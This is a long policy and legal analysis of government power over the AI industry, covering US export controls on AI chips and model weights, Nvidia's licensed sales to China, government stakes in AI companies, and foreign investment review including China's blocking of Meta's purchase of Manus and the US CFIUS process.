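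The regulations also let the bureau tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer, even if the published rules do not require one. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and the bureau need not publish it. Officials can use such a letter to stop an imminent shipment that they learn will end up in a missile laboratory, but also to avoid explaining a policy in public. In August 2022 the bureau used letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and it published a general rule only in October.

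Most agencies would have to justify such decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. The export law exempts almost everything officials do under it from that Act's main requirements, including public comment on new rules and ordinary court review. A company that thinks the bureau refused it a licence for a bad reason therefore cannot bring the usual suit asking a judge whether the decision was arbitrary.

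It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. *Out of Control*, by Teter, recounts that the federal appeals court in Washington has compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate attempt with little chance of success. In 2022 the same court read the Act broadly enough to let the bureau restrict a Chinese textile company over human rights abuses. Teter thinks the court misread the law, because the provision behind the Entity List refers to weapons, terrorism, military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

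Congress wrote into the Act that officials should use unilateral controls only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests, and should consider the effect on American technological leadership. With so little court review, these limits depend mostly on officials' willingness to observe them.

Teter doubts that willingness because of what happened to the Affiliates Rule. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months it suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China's agreement to halt restrictions on exports of rare earth metals. Teter infers that the government saw the rule as a bargaining chip in a trade war and never thought it essential to security. This inference is a little hasty, because missiles and fighter aircraft contain rare earths, and governments have long traded one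 security measure for another. But a company affected by the rule would have found it hard to tell whether the government was acting for security or for trade, and no court would have made the government explain.

### A rule repealed by press release

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had focused on China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, partly because Chinese companies could get around the old controls by renting computing power abroad.

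The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy chips more or less freely. China and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world had a presumption of approval up to a national limit.

The limit was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for each country through 2027. A chip's rating is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. Each country's limit was therefore about 50,000 H100s, though data centre operators that met American security standards could get more.

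The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had already published the weights. It was the first American export control written specifically for AI models.

Chip companies objected, as did friendly governments whose countries were in the middle tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release, said that officials would not enforce it, and promised a replacement. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. An exporter that ignored it was still breaking a regulation and relying on officials to keep an informal promise, which gave little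 security to anyone building a data centre.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered whether the Congressional Review Act of 1996 applied to the press release. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the GAO's decision of 12 May 2026 printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

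The GAO first distinguished the planned repeal of the rule from the refusal to enforce it. The department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so Congress had no final repeal to review. But the order not to enforce the rule was already in effect.

It then checked that order against the legal definition of a rule, which is an agency statement that applies to the future and implements policy. The order met the definition because the Commerce Department issued it under its own statutory powers and was not just passing on a presidential decision, because it applied to every exporter from then on, and because it changed the government's policy.

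The department replied that it had not taken a final action and had only told the public how it would use its discretion. It relied on a test that courts use to decide when a company may sue. The GAO answered that Congress's right to oversee an agency does not depend on whether a private party could sue. The order was also not provisional, since the department had not asked for comments or described it as a draft.

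That left only the Act's exceptions, which cover rules for a single identified party, rules about an agency's internal management, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders. The department's strongest argument was the procedural exception, because every agency has to choose which violations to pursue first. The GAO had accepted such choices before, as when the Education Department delayed penalties for people who missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest continued to accrue. The chip announcement went further, because licence requirements stopped applying to the whole industry. The GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that the department should have sent it to Congress first.

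The decision had little practical force. The GAO cannot give agencies orders, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from enforcing the decision. By Senate practice, once such a decision is published, senators can use the Act's special procedure to reject the rule, but the President can veto their resolution. Still, review under the Act was one of the few procedural checks that the export law had left in place, and the GAO was right to apply it. Otherwise, agencies could avoid review by ignoring a rule instead of repealing it, and they would have little reason to repeal rules properly.

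A policy for the whole industry has to go to Congress, but an "is informed" letter to one company does not, because rules about a single party are exempt. The exemption removes the check where it would be more useful, since an official who wants to punish a company needs the letter far more than the policy.

An interim rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had already used export law directly against two of Anthropic's models by then, so removing the control did not end its power to restrict models.

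### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia responded to the controls of 2022 and 2023 by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. One of these, the H20, was much weaker than the company's best chips for training models but was good at running them. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the published limits had not changed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders that it could no longer use.

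Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August it emerged that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it.

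The Chinese government was less keen on the deal. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips, Phenomenal World reports. At the same time, China's antitrust regulator announced its preliminary finding against Nvidia. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. The US government's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

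On 8 December 2025, some weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, as measured under the regulations. A new licensing rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance rating below 21,000, provided that their memory speed was also under a set limit.

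*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for export. The exporter must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that the chips will not go to military users. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Their total processing power may not exceed half that of the chips of the same model that the company has shipped to American customers. The count starts with the chip's first commercial shipment, so this limit is generous for a chip that had already been on sale for more than a year.

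China again delayed imports by telling companies that it would approve them only in special cases, such as for university research. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under China's own import licences followed in August. Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

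Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because China had not let them in.

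These two figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either most of them did not count as sales in that quarter or the estimate of the stockpile is too high. By the start of December 2026 Nvidia had announced no plan to resume shipments, and an American licence to sell H200s had little value to anyone.

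### Can the government charge for permission?

The American Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates insisted on this in 1787 because they feared that Congress would tax their crops. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a small harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge of 15 per cent of revenue has the same defect, since it also depends on the value of the goods sold.

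Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weak basis for the government to call the charge a bargain and not a tax. Nvidia could not sell the chips without a licence, and courts are generally suspicious when officials withhold a permit to get something they could not lawfully demand. The government could argue more convincingly that chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and sent straight from Asia to China are not exported from any American state.

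The second problem is that the export law forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The government could argue that the companies would be paying to make sales, not to have their applications processed. But a judge might find this unconvincing, because the bureau reportedly began to issue the H20 licences only after Nvidia had agreed to pay.

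The 25 per cent charge on the H200 has a firmer legal basis. The licensing rule favours only chips that leave from the United States, and requires testing there. The chips must therefore pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. A presidential proclamation of January 2026 imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. Because the government collects the money as an import duty and the licensing office never handles a payment, the charge largely avoids the ban on licence fees.

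The tariff may not entirely avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. Chips that enter under this scheme are later exported from an American state, so the government can no longer argue that the ban doesn't cover them because they ship from abroad. The tariff exempts imports that help build up the American technology supply chain, so it falls heavily on chips that are only passing through. Customs law normally refunds most of an import duty when the owner re-exports the goods, so the scheme would raise almost nothing unless the government withheld that refund. A court that considered these features together might treat the tariff as an export tax collected at the port of entry, while a court that considered the tariff alone would treat it as an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

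The law that supports the tariff is also meant for imports that threaten national security. The chip enters the country only because another security rule requires it to be tested there, so it is hard to see how importing it poses a threat.

Quite possibly no court will ever decide these questions. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, but they need licences from the government they would be suing. Ordinary taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they think the government has collected money unlawfully. The tariff is still an improvement on the H20 arrangement, because the government published the rate and conditions, and they apply to any company with a similar chip. A company could read them before investing, which was impossible with the H20 percentage because Trump and Huang settled it in conversation.

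### The security case for and against selling

Huang argued for years that the United States is safer if China depends on American chips. Developers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with it, and the revenue pays for research into its next chips. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei get its customers and the money to catch up. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

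Opponents of chip sales to China argue that computing power is the main thing China's AI developers lack. Chips that run shopping chatbots can also run military models, and a promise of civilian use is hard to check once the chips are in China. In 2025 a group of security experts and former officials, some from Trump's first administration, wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep". Their objection applies more strongly to the H200, which is good for training models as well as running them.

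Export controls could make AI progress slower and more expensive without stopping it. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it argues that DeepSeek's success poses a dilemma for supporters of the controls. In its account, either the company obeyed the controls and managed without the best American chips, or it used smuggled chips and the controls had failed. Controls can be worth having even if some chips are smuggled, though it helps to know how many.

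Chinese labs may have access to many restricted chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. An export lawyer suggested to the publication that Chinese companies may have trained the models in data centres abroad. This supports the argument for better enforcement, since the labs would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for chips they could easily replace. It also means that refusing to sell the H200 achieves less than it seems to, because the labs already have access to better chips.

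China's conduct is the best evidence against Huang's argument. Chinese officials noticed that buying American chips could make the country dependent on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's superior products. The United States offered the chips on fairly generous terms and China mostly turned them down, so the sales produced neither much dependence nor much revenue. China's response showed that its officials either expect to manage without American chips or are willing to accept major sacrifices to become able to.

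The November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small number for a company that trains large models. The rule also adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a risk of diversion. It took effect on the day of publication, followed by a 60-day comment period.

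The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule, but it gave no reason for mentioning this. Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their regulations. If the bureau has the expertise in export controls, it would be useful to know whether it agreed with the rule.

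### When the regulator has a stake

The H20 payment differs from the taxes that a government collects from every profitable company, which few people think are enough to disqualify it from regulating them. Congress sets the corporate tax rate by law, and the rate is the same across industries, whereas the H20 payment came from a bargain with particular companies over a decision that officials could make either way.

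Taking a share of the revenue also confused the decision about whether to allow exports. A chip that would help a hostile army is no less helpful after the government takes 15 or 25 per cent of the price, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless one. A charge could in principle compensate the public for a small risk, but it would have to rise with the danger and not just with the price, as a flat percentage does.

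Some evidence suggests that the wish to sell affected the bureau's work. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to Miller & Chevalier, in roughly the same period the bureau took longer on average to process licence applications than before.

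Trump's wish for a trade deal with China and Huang's access to him probably explain the H200 decision better than the Treasury's share does. The payment mattered more as a way to present a concession to China as a good deal for America. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion in chips that Nvidia sold in its best quarter, it raised about $600 million, roughly what the federal government takes in every hour. Nor did the prospective revenue stop the government from tightening the rules in November, even though the investment bank Jefferies estimated the changes could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year.

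An ownership stake gives the government a larger and more lasting financial interest. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Most of this money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel to build factories and supply the military, but had not yet paid.

Investors may recognise the problem of a government changing the terms after they have committed their money. Intel had planned its factories around the grants, then had to give up shares to receive them. In return, the government paid sooner and dropped some conditions, including a right to share in profits. It also took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even so, other companies with government grants now have to wonder whether their terms are final.

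The stake also gives the government a reason to favour Intel. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the investment, also licenses chip exports and investigates whether imported chips threaten national security. A tariff on foreign chips or a refused licence for a competitor could raise the value of the government's shares. This could influence even honest officials, because it is easy to believe that a decision is good for the country if it is also good for a company the country partly owns. Intel warned investors that having the American government as a large shareholder could harm its sales abroad, where it earns most of its revenue. Foreign governments may find it harder to treat Intel as an ordinary supplier.

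In early June 2026 Trump said he wanted the public to own part of the leading AI companies too. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that no legal mechanism for this existed. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who rarely agrees with Trump, wanted the public to own half. Later that month Trump said of the American people that a stake would "make 'em rich", according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

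If AI makes a few companies enormously valuable and puts many people out of work, public ownership of shares would give the public some of the gains. A stake could also make the government's promises more credible, because the government would lose money if it damaged the company. But that incentive protects only companies in which the government holds shares, and it may also protect them from penalties they deserve.

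At OpenAI's reported value of $850 billion, a 5 per cent government stake would be worth $42.5 billion, far more than anything from chip sales. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose $4.25 billion on paper. With the 50 per cent stake Sanders proposed, it would lose $42.5 billion. The government also tests OpenAI's models, buys them for its armed forces and decides whether to bring antitrust cases against OpenAI's competitors, including those in which it might own no stake.

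Government ownership may appeal to AI companies partly because a government that owns shares in a company would find it awkward to let it fail. In July OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

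The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats government stakes in AI labs as part of a "soft nationalization" already under way, in which the labs stay in private hands but work more and more like strategic infrastructure. The precedent is the government's stake in Intel. That comparison has limits, because Intel needed the government's money and the leading labs have easily raised their own. To get shares in the labs, the government would have to buy them at a very high price, persuade the companies to give them away, or find a law that lets it take them.

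*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026, and that OpenAI was considering its own ways to share its wealth. Apparently the government was not given any of these shares and had taken no stake in either company by early December. A fund that is truly independent of the government would avoid most of the conflict of interest, because officials would have no shareholding to protect.

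Other gifts raise a milder form of the same problem. On 20 November, after Anthropic had raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one of its founders planned a large donation to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) reports that he did not name the donor or give the amount. Earlier that year, the same administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and restricted two of its models. A company in that position has good reason to be generous to a programme that bears the President's name, though the founder may simply want to help children.

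## Foreign ownership: China's ban on the Manus sale and American investment review

Foreign investment review lets governments examine foreign purchases of AI companies on security grounds and impose conditions on them, block them or undo them. In April 2026 China used this power to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, although Manus had moved to Singapore the year before.

### A company that left China

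Manus is an AI agent, a program that can research a market or code an app with little human help. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. *China rejects foreign acquisition of an AI agent project*, by the Chinese lawyers Zhou and Dong (2026), reports that the founders set up a foreign holding structure through Hong Kong in 2023, along with a company in Singapore.

The Manus agent came out in March 2025 and quickly became famous. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million the next month, and the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, as Deutscher reports in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). It laid off staff in China in the process, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

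Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes such moves as common among Chinese start-ups that want foreign capital and looser rules on exports and data. American rules that took effect in January 2025 gave them another reason to move by restricting American investment in some Chinese AI companies. But companies that moved to Singapore have often been disappointed. Fortune (2026) cites TikTok, which still had to deal with the US government, and the clothing company Shein.

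In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. American officials had good reason to welcome these promises, but Chinese officials saw them as a successful company cutting its last ties to the country.

China's Commerce Ministry announced an investigation in January. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where both were living. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them not to leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the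 country.

In a one-line statement on 27 April, the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) notes that the commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, and Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law. President Trump was due in Beijing less than a month later, so the ban may have been useful in negotiations, but there is no public evidence that officials intended it for that purpose.

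Undoing the purchase took months. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Meta shut Manus out of its internal data systems at the start of June. The founders were then seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus said it would delete some users' data from on or after 29 December 2025, the date of the purchase.

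That month Beijing was also planning to lift the travel bans, and Xiao told employees that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reports that by September the founders were running an independent company again.

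### Who reviews, and what they owe the company

The commission acted under its *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which took effect in January 2021. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2020), China adopted them because officials had lost some of their power to refuse purchases. Under pressure from its trading partners, the country had let foreigners invest freely outside a published list of restricted sectors.

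An office headed by the commission and the Commerce Ministry conducts the reviews. Investors must notify it before they buy into defence industries or take control of a company in an "important" or "key" field that bears on national security, including information technology and internet services. The measures do not define "important" or "key". Control means at least half the shares, or enough influence over the company's board, staff, finances or technology.

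The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review an investment, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 more for a special one. That makes 105 working days, or 21 weeks, but the office can extend the special review with no fixed limit. The investor may not complete the purchase in the meantime. If it already has, the office can order it to sell and restore the earlier situation, as happened to Meta.

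The Manus case is legally difficult because one foreign company bought another. The measures cover investments made "directly or indirectly" in China, including purchases of a Chinese company's shares or assets. Zhou and Dong point out that Manus's Chinese companies still existed, so the buyer of the foreign parent would also get them. They also argue that the technology and data had left China without the necessary approvals and therefore still legally belonged to a Chinese company.

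The first argument is sound, but it explains only why China could control what happened to the remaining Chinese companies. Undoing the whole purchase requires the second argument, which is weaker. If the founders exported technology without a licence, the obvious response is to enforce the export law. Treating the technology as if it had never left would let officials claim authority over almost any company founded in China, however long ago it moved.

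The office must give the company its decision in writing, but the measures do not require it to explain or publish the decision. The National People's Congress' *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) lets foreign-owned businesses challenge ordinary administrative decisions in court, but makes security review decisions final. Officials who abuse their powers can be disciplined or prosecuted, but that does not restore the company's purchase.

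Outsiders therefore have to guess why China blocked the sale. Kenneth Zhou suggests that officials worried about exports of technology, data connected to China, and an attempt to evade regulation by moving abroad. Zhou and Dong put more weight on the rivalry with the United States, arguing that Meta lacked a good AI agent and Manus would have given it one.

The officials' reason for objecting matters to founders considering similar sales. The company could have addressed an objection to unlicensed exports by applying for licences and leaving sensitive data behind, but those steps would not have saved the sale if officials objected to strengthening an American competitor.

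### China's promises to private business

A year before the ban, China adopted its first law devoted to private business, the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025. At a meeting that February, President Xi Jinping had told entrepreneurs that he supported private companies. The Commerce Ministry counts 26 uses of "equality", "fairness" and "equal treatment" in the law's 78 articles.

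Local government is one of the main targets of China's Private Economy Promotion Law. Chen reports in *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement* that the law bans officials from enforcing rules for profit, after long-standing complaints about authorities that pursue companies from other regions. In *A Great Leap Forward*, Xu (2025) considers the law a structural reform that gives private business a place in the constitutional order. NPC Observer's *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025) is more sceptical because the law lacks concrete measures to hold the government to its obligations.

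The Manus case supports the sceptics, even though the ban did not clearly break any of these promises. The planning commission that banned the sale was one of the law's main drafters. The Foreign Investment Law has the same weakness. It requires local governments to keep their commitments to foreign investors, but not the central government, which conducts the security reviews. It also provides for fair compensation for expropriation, while the security measures provide none to an investor who has to sell.

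China has continued to open some sectors to foreign investors, as the law firm Dechert notes in *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. An investor in a Chinese battery factory or hotel may have little to fear from the Manus decision. AI investors needed a narrower promise that they could sell the company they had helped to build, or at least find out in advance that they could not.

### What founders and investors learned

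State intervention does not appear to have ruined Manus. In October 2026 it raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Deutscher reports a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had offered.

But Manus's annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had also grown, from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June 2026, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Meta paid about 20 times revenue ($2 billion ÷ $100 million), while the October valuation was about 8 times revenue ($4 billion ÷ $500 million). The ban does not explain the whole fall, because investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company grows, and prices across the AI industry had also changed. Still, the comparison does not support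 the claim that losing its most likely foreign buyers had no effect on Manus's value.

Meta lost the gain from this growth even if it got back the full price it paid. An investor who fears the same treatment will offer less for the next Chinese start-up, or demand that the founders leave China before they build anything valuable. Such demands would drive out the companies that the ban was supposed to keep.

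The travel bans probably made a deeper impression on founders than the loss of the sale, because founders who register a company in Singapore may still have parents in China. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, thinks Beijing wanted to signal clearly that it would prevent talent, data and capital from leaking out of strategic industries, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Founders certainly noticed, but they couldn't tell from the single-line statement how widely it applied.

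China then put more of its policy into written rules on overseas investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes them as a sweeping framework for controlling the movement of capital and people across the border. Lawyers at Freshfields warn in Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* that individuals can be personally liable.

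From 15 September, officials could also stop people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking export rules in ways that might threaten industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among foreign companies and ordinary citizens. Chinese officials replied that the rules would not restrict normal travel and were partly a response to growing security risks abroad, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026).

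These rules are an improvement on learning the policy from a ban, because founders can read them before they start a company. But the rules are so broad that founders mostly learn from them that officials will decide later. Manus was reportedly considering a joint venture in China that would let it list its shares in Hong Kong, though not before 2027. If that becomes the normal way for investors to cash out, Chinese AI companies can still attract capital, but Beijing will control the terms.

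### The American committee

The American counterpart of the Chinese review office is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. It can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Control has no fixed threshold and depends on whether the investor could decide important matters.

Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some smaller investments in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. It usually cannot review an investment that gives the shareholder only dividends and annual reports.

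Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in critical technology, and cases in which an investor at least 49 per cent owned by a foreign government acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business. Companies often file anyway, because an unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely, while a cleared deal is generally safe from later review unless the companies gave false information or broke the conditions of clearance.

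The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension, though companies often withdraw and refile to gain time. The committee can clear a deal or impose conditions, such as keeping foreign owners away from certain data. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and to do so he must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and that other laws would not deal with the threat adequately.

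Zhou and Dong argue that the United States would have acted as China did if a Chinese company had indirectly bought an American AI start-up. American presidents have undone completed purchases. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up the American part of an app it had bought in 2017. Moving a headquarters has not always protected a buyer either. In 2018 Trump blocked the chip company Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm while Broadcom was moving from Singapore to the United States, a move that would have made it harder for the committee that reviews foreign investment to treat Broadcom as foreign.

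But American law gives the committee authority only over a company's American business. In 2016 President Obama stopped Chinese investors from buying the American operations of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. He did not claim authority over its German operations, though the whole purchase then collapsed. If an American start-up had truly moved all its operations abroad, officials would have to rely on export law to control the technology it took with it.

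Politics can make the American system unpredictable too. In January 2025 President Biden, who had opposed the sale during an election campaign, blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel after the committee failed to agree. Trump had also opposed the sale, but in June, with the alliance with Japan unchanged, he allowed it in return for a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters.

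### The right to see the evidence

Congress has barred courts from reviewing the President's findings about a foreign purchase, but *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) gave companies a limited right to a fair procedure. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range without notifying CFIUS. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects and remove what it had installed, but did not explain what the danger was.

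The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it could not question the President's security judgement, but it could review whether the government had treated Ralls fairly in reaching it. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government could not take them without due process. The government had to tell Ralls of the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court rejected the argument that Ralls had forfeited these rights by buying the projects before notifying the government.

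This right is modest, because the government can keep classified evidence secret and the President can listen to a good answer and still reach the same decision. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls gave up the wind farms. But seeing the evidence can help a company correct a mistake or propose a cheaper solution. Ralls had said other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the range, and it might have learned why the government considered Ralls's turbines more dangerous.

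### Gulf money in American labs

The most valuable American labs have taken money from Gulf states. MGX, an investment company created by Abu Dhabi's government, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. At xAI's reported value of about $230 billion, that bought a stake of roughly 1.3 per cent.

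These are minority stakes, and none is publicly known to carry a seat on a lab's board. MGX does have a board seat at the company that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, in which it holds 15 per cent. Without a board seat or access to technical information, an investment in a lab may fall outside the committee's powers. The requirement to report large government-backed stakes is also unlikely to apply, because it starts at a quarter of the company, which would cost $212.5 billion for OpenAI at a value of $850 billion.

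A shareholder can have influence without any votes, because a lab that needs more money will not want to offend someone who may provide it. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused on security grounds to let Saudi investors buy Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, while an Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million worth. A year later Dario Amodei told employees in a memo published by Wired that the company would seek Gulf investment, but conceded that the hope of further money could give the investors some soft power.

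MGX's shares in three competing labs also raise an antitrust question. An investor in all three has less reason to want them to compete hard, and could pass on what it learns from one to another. The risk is small if MGX sees only what other minority shareholders see.

The committee's proceedings are confidential and it does not normally confirm its reviews, so it is hard to tell what it has examined. One case leaked in 2023, when Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. No comparable order against a Gulf investor in a leading lab has become public. That could mean that the committee approved the investments, found no security problem, or lacked authority over them.

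In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to create a faster route for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury's plan, the Known Investor Program, would let investors submit information about their owners, management and ties to hostile countries before they have a particular deal. The committee could then review each deal more quickly, because it would already know the buyer. In return, investors would have to limit their ties to China and other adversaries.

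This is a sensible way to treat a fund that invests often. It would be more predictable than the present system if the government published the conditions and applied them to everyone. A roughly similar older exemption has relieved certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand of some requirements, partly because those countries screen foreign investment themselves.

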